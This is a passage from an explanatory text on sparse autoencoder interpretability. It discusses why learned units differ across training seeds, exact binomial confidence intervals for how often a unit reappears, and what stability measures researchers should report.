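In the first section's example, an SAE has 1,000 units for 5,000 features. If each run perfectly recovers 1,000 features at random, only 20 per cent of its units will appear in a second run, although every unit is correct. Paulo and Belrose found units in real SAEs that might likewise be correct but missing from another run. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation was accurate, but its cosine similarity with its matched unit in the other run was only 0.10.

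Spare capacity has a similar effect. Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 units for 80 planted features. The MCC with the true features was 0.95, but the MCC between runs was 0.77. They explain that several spare units can be good matches for the same feature, so runs differ in which ones they learn. The first MCC also averages only the best match for each of the 80 features, while the second averages all 160 units. If the best 80 units agreed between runs at 0.95, the overall average would be 0.77 if the other 80 agreed at only 0.59.

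*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* lists four conditions that together would be enough for two SAEs to converge on the same units as the data grow: they have the same objective, their samples represent the same distribution, training comes close to the best solution for each sample, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the units. If two runs disagree, at least one of these conditions has failed or the sample was too small. Only the uniqueness condition concerns whether the data and the objective determine a single set of features.

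Part of the disagreement between ordinary SAEs comes from how they learn, and better training can reduce it. Choi and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with an iterative search, and runs agreed more closely on both language and image models. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each unit's encoder weights to its decoder direction and also reports better agreement.

### How much can a few runs show?

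Suppose a researcher finds an interesting unit, retrains the SAE five times and finds a match in four of the runs. The observed reappearance rate is 0.8, but the true rate p could be very different. The lower end of an exact 95 per cent interval is the rate at which four or more matches would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025,

which gives p = 0.28. The upper end is the rate at which four or fewer matches would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. It solves 1 − p⁵ = 0.025, which gives 0.99. So the unit might appear in nearly every run or in little more than a quarter of them.

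| Matches | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 to 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.28 to 0.99 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.94 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

A researcher would need 72 retrainings without a failure to show by this method that a unit reappears at least 95 per cent of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues' 95 comparisons are enough for that, but few groups would have the compute to run that many on a large model.

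Whether a unit counts as stable also depends on the number of runs. Lim and colleagues call a unit stable if it has a match in both of two other runs. A unit that reappears half of the time would pass this test one time in four, but only one time in 16 if it had to match in four other runs. A study with more seeds will therefore tend to report fewer stable units, even if its SAEs are no worse.

A few runs can describe a whole dictionary more precisely than they can describe a single unit, because each comparison covers thousands of units. But those units all come from the same few runs, so they aren't independent evidence about what another seed would do. Nine SAEs make 36 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent either, because each SAE is in eight of them and one unusual run would affect all eight.

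People who can't retrain, such as users of a published dictionary, could try to predict stability from a single run. The six statistics Lim and colleagues used for this carried over well from a small Pythia model to larger ones. On GPT-2 the prediction was worse than guessing (an AUROC of 0.41), but rescaling the statistics to suit that model raised the AUROC to 0.77. That is good enough to choose which units to study first, but too weak to certify that any one of them is stable.

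### What to report

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. A single percentage would be hard to interpret because the matching rule alone can change it so much. Researchers should therefore also report the rule, the threshold, the number of runs, and whether the data, their order or the starting weights changed between runs. Lim et al., Gerasimov et al., and Paulo and Belrose all kept the data order fixed, which probably made their runs easier to match.

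For a whole dictionary, the number of matched units is as useful as the percentage matched, and a paper should report both along with the number of units that ever fire. The spread of reappearance rates is more informative than their average, because an average of 0.75 could mean that every unit reappears in three out of four runs, or that some units reappear in every run and others never do. Matching against a randomly rotated dictionary shows how many matches to expect by chance.

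A claim about one unit needs the number of matches, the number of retrainings and the interval, along with evidence that the matched units do the same thing. The correlation between their activations tests whether they respond to the same inputs. To test whether they have the same effects, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests removing each unit of a matched pair in turn and comparing the changes in the network's output. It also suggests reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have a high cosine similarity. If a unit has no match in the other runs, the researcher can still describe what it does in its own SAE, and can test whether its subspace reappears before claiming anything more general.
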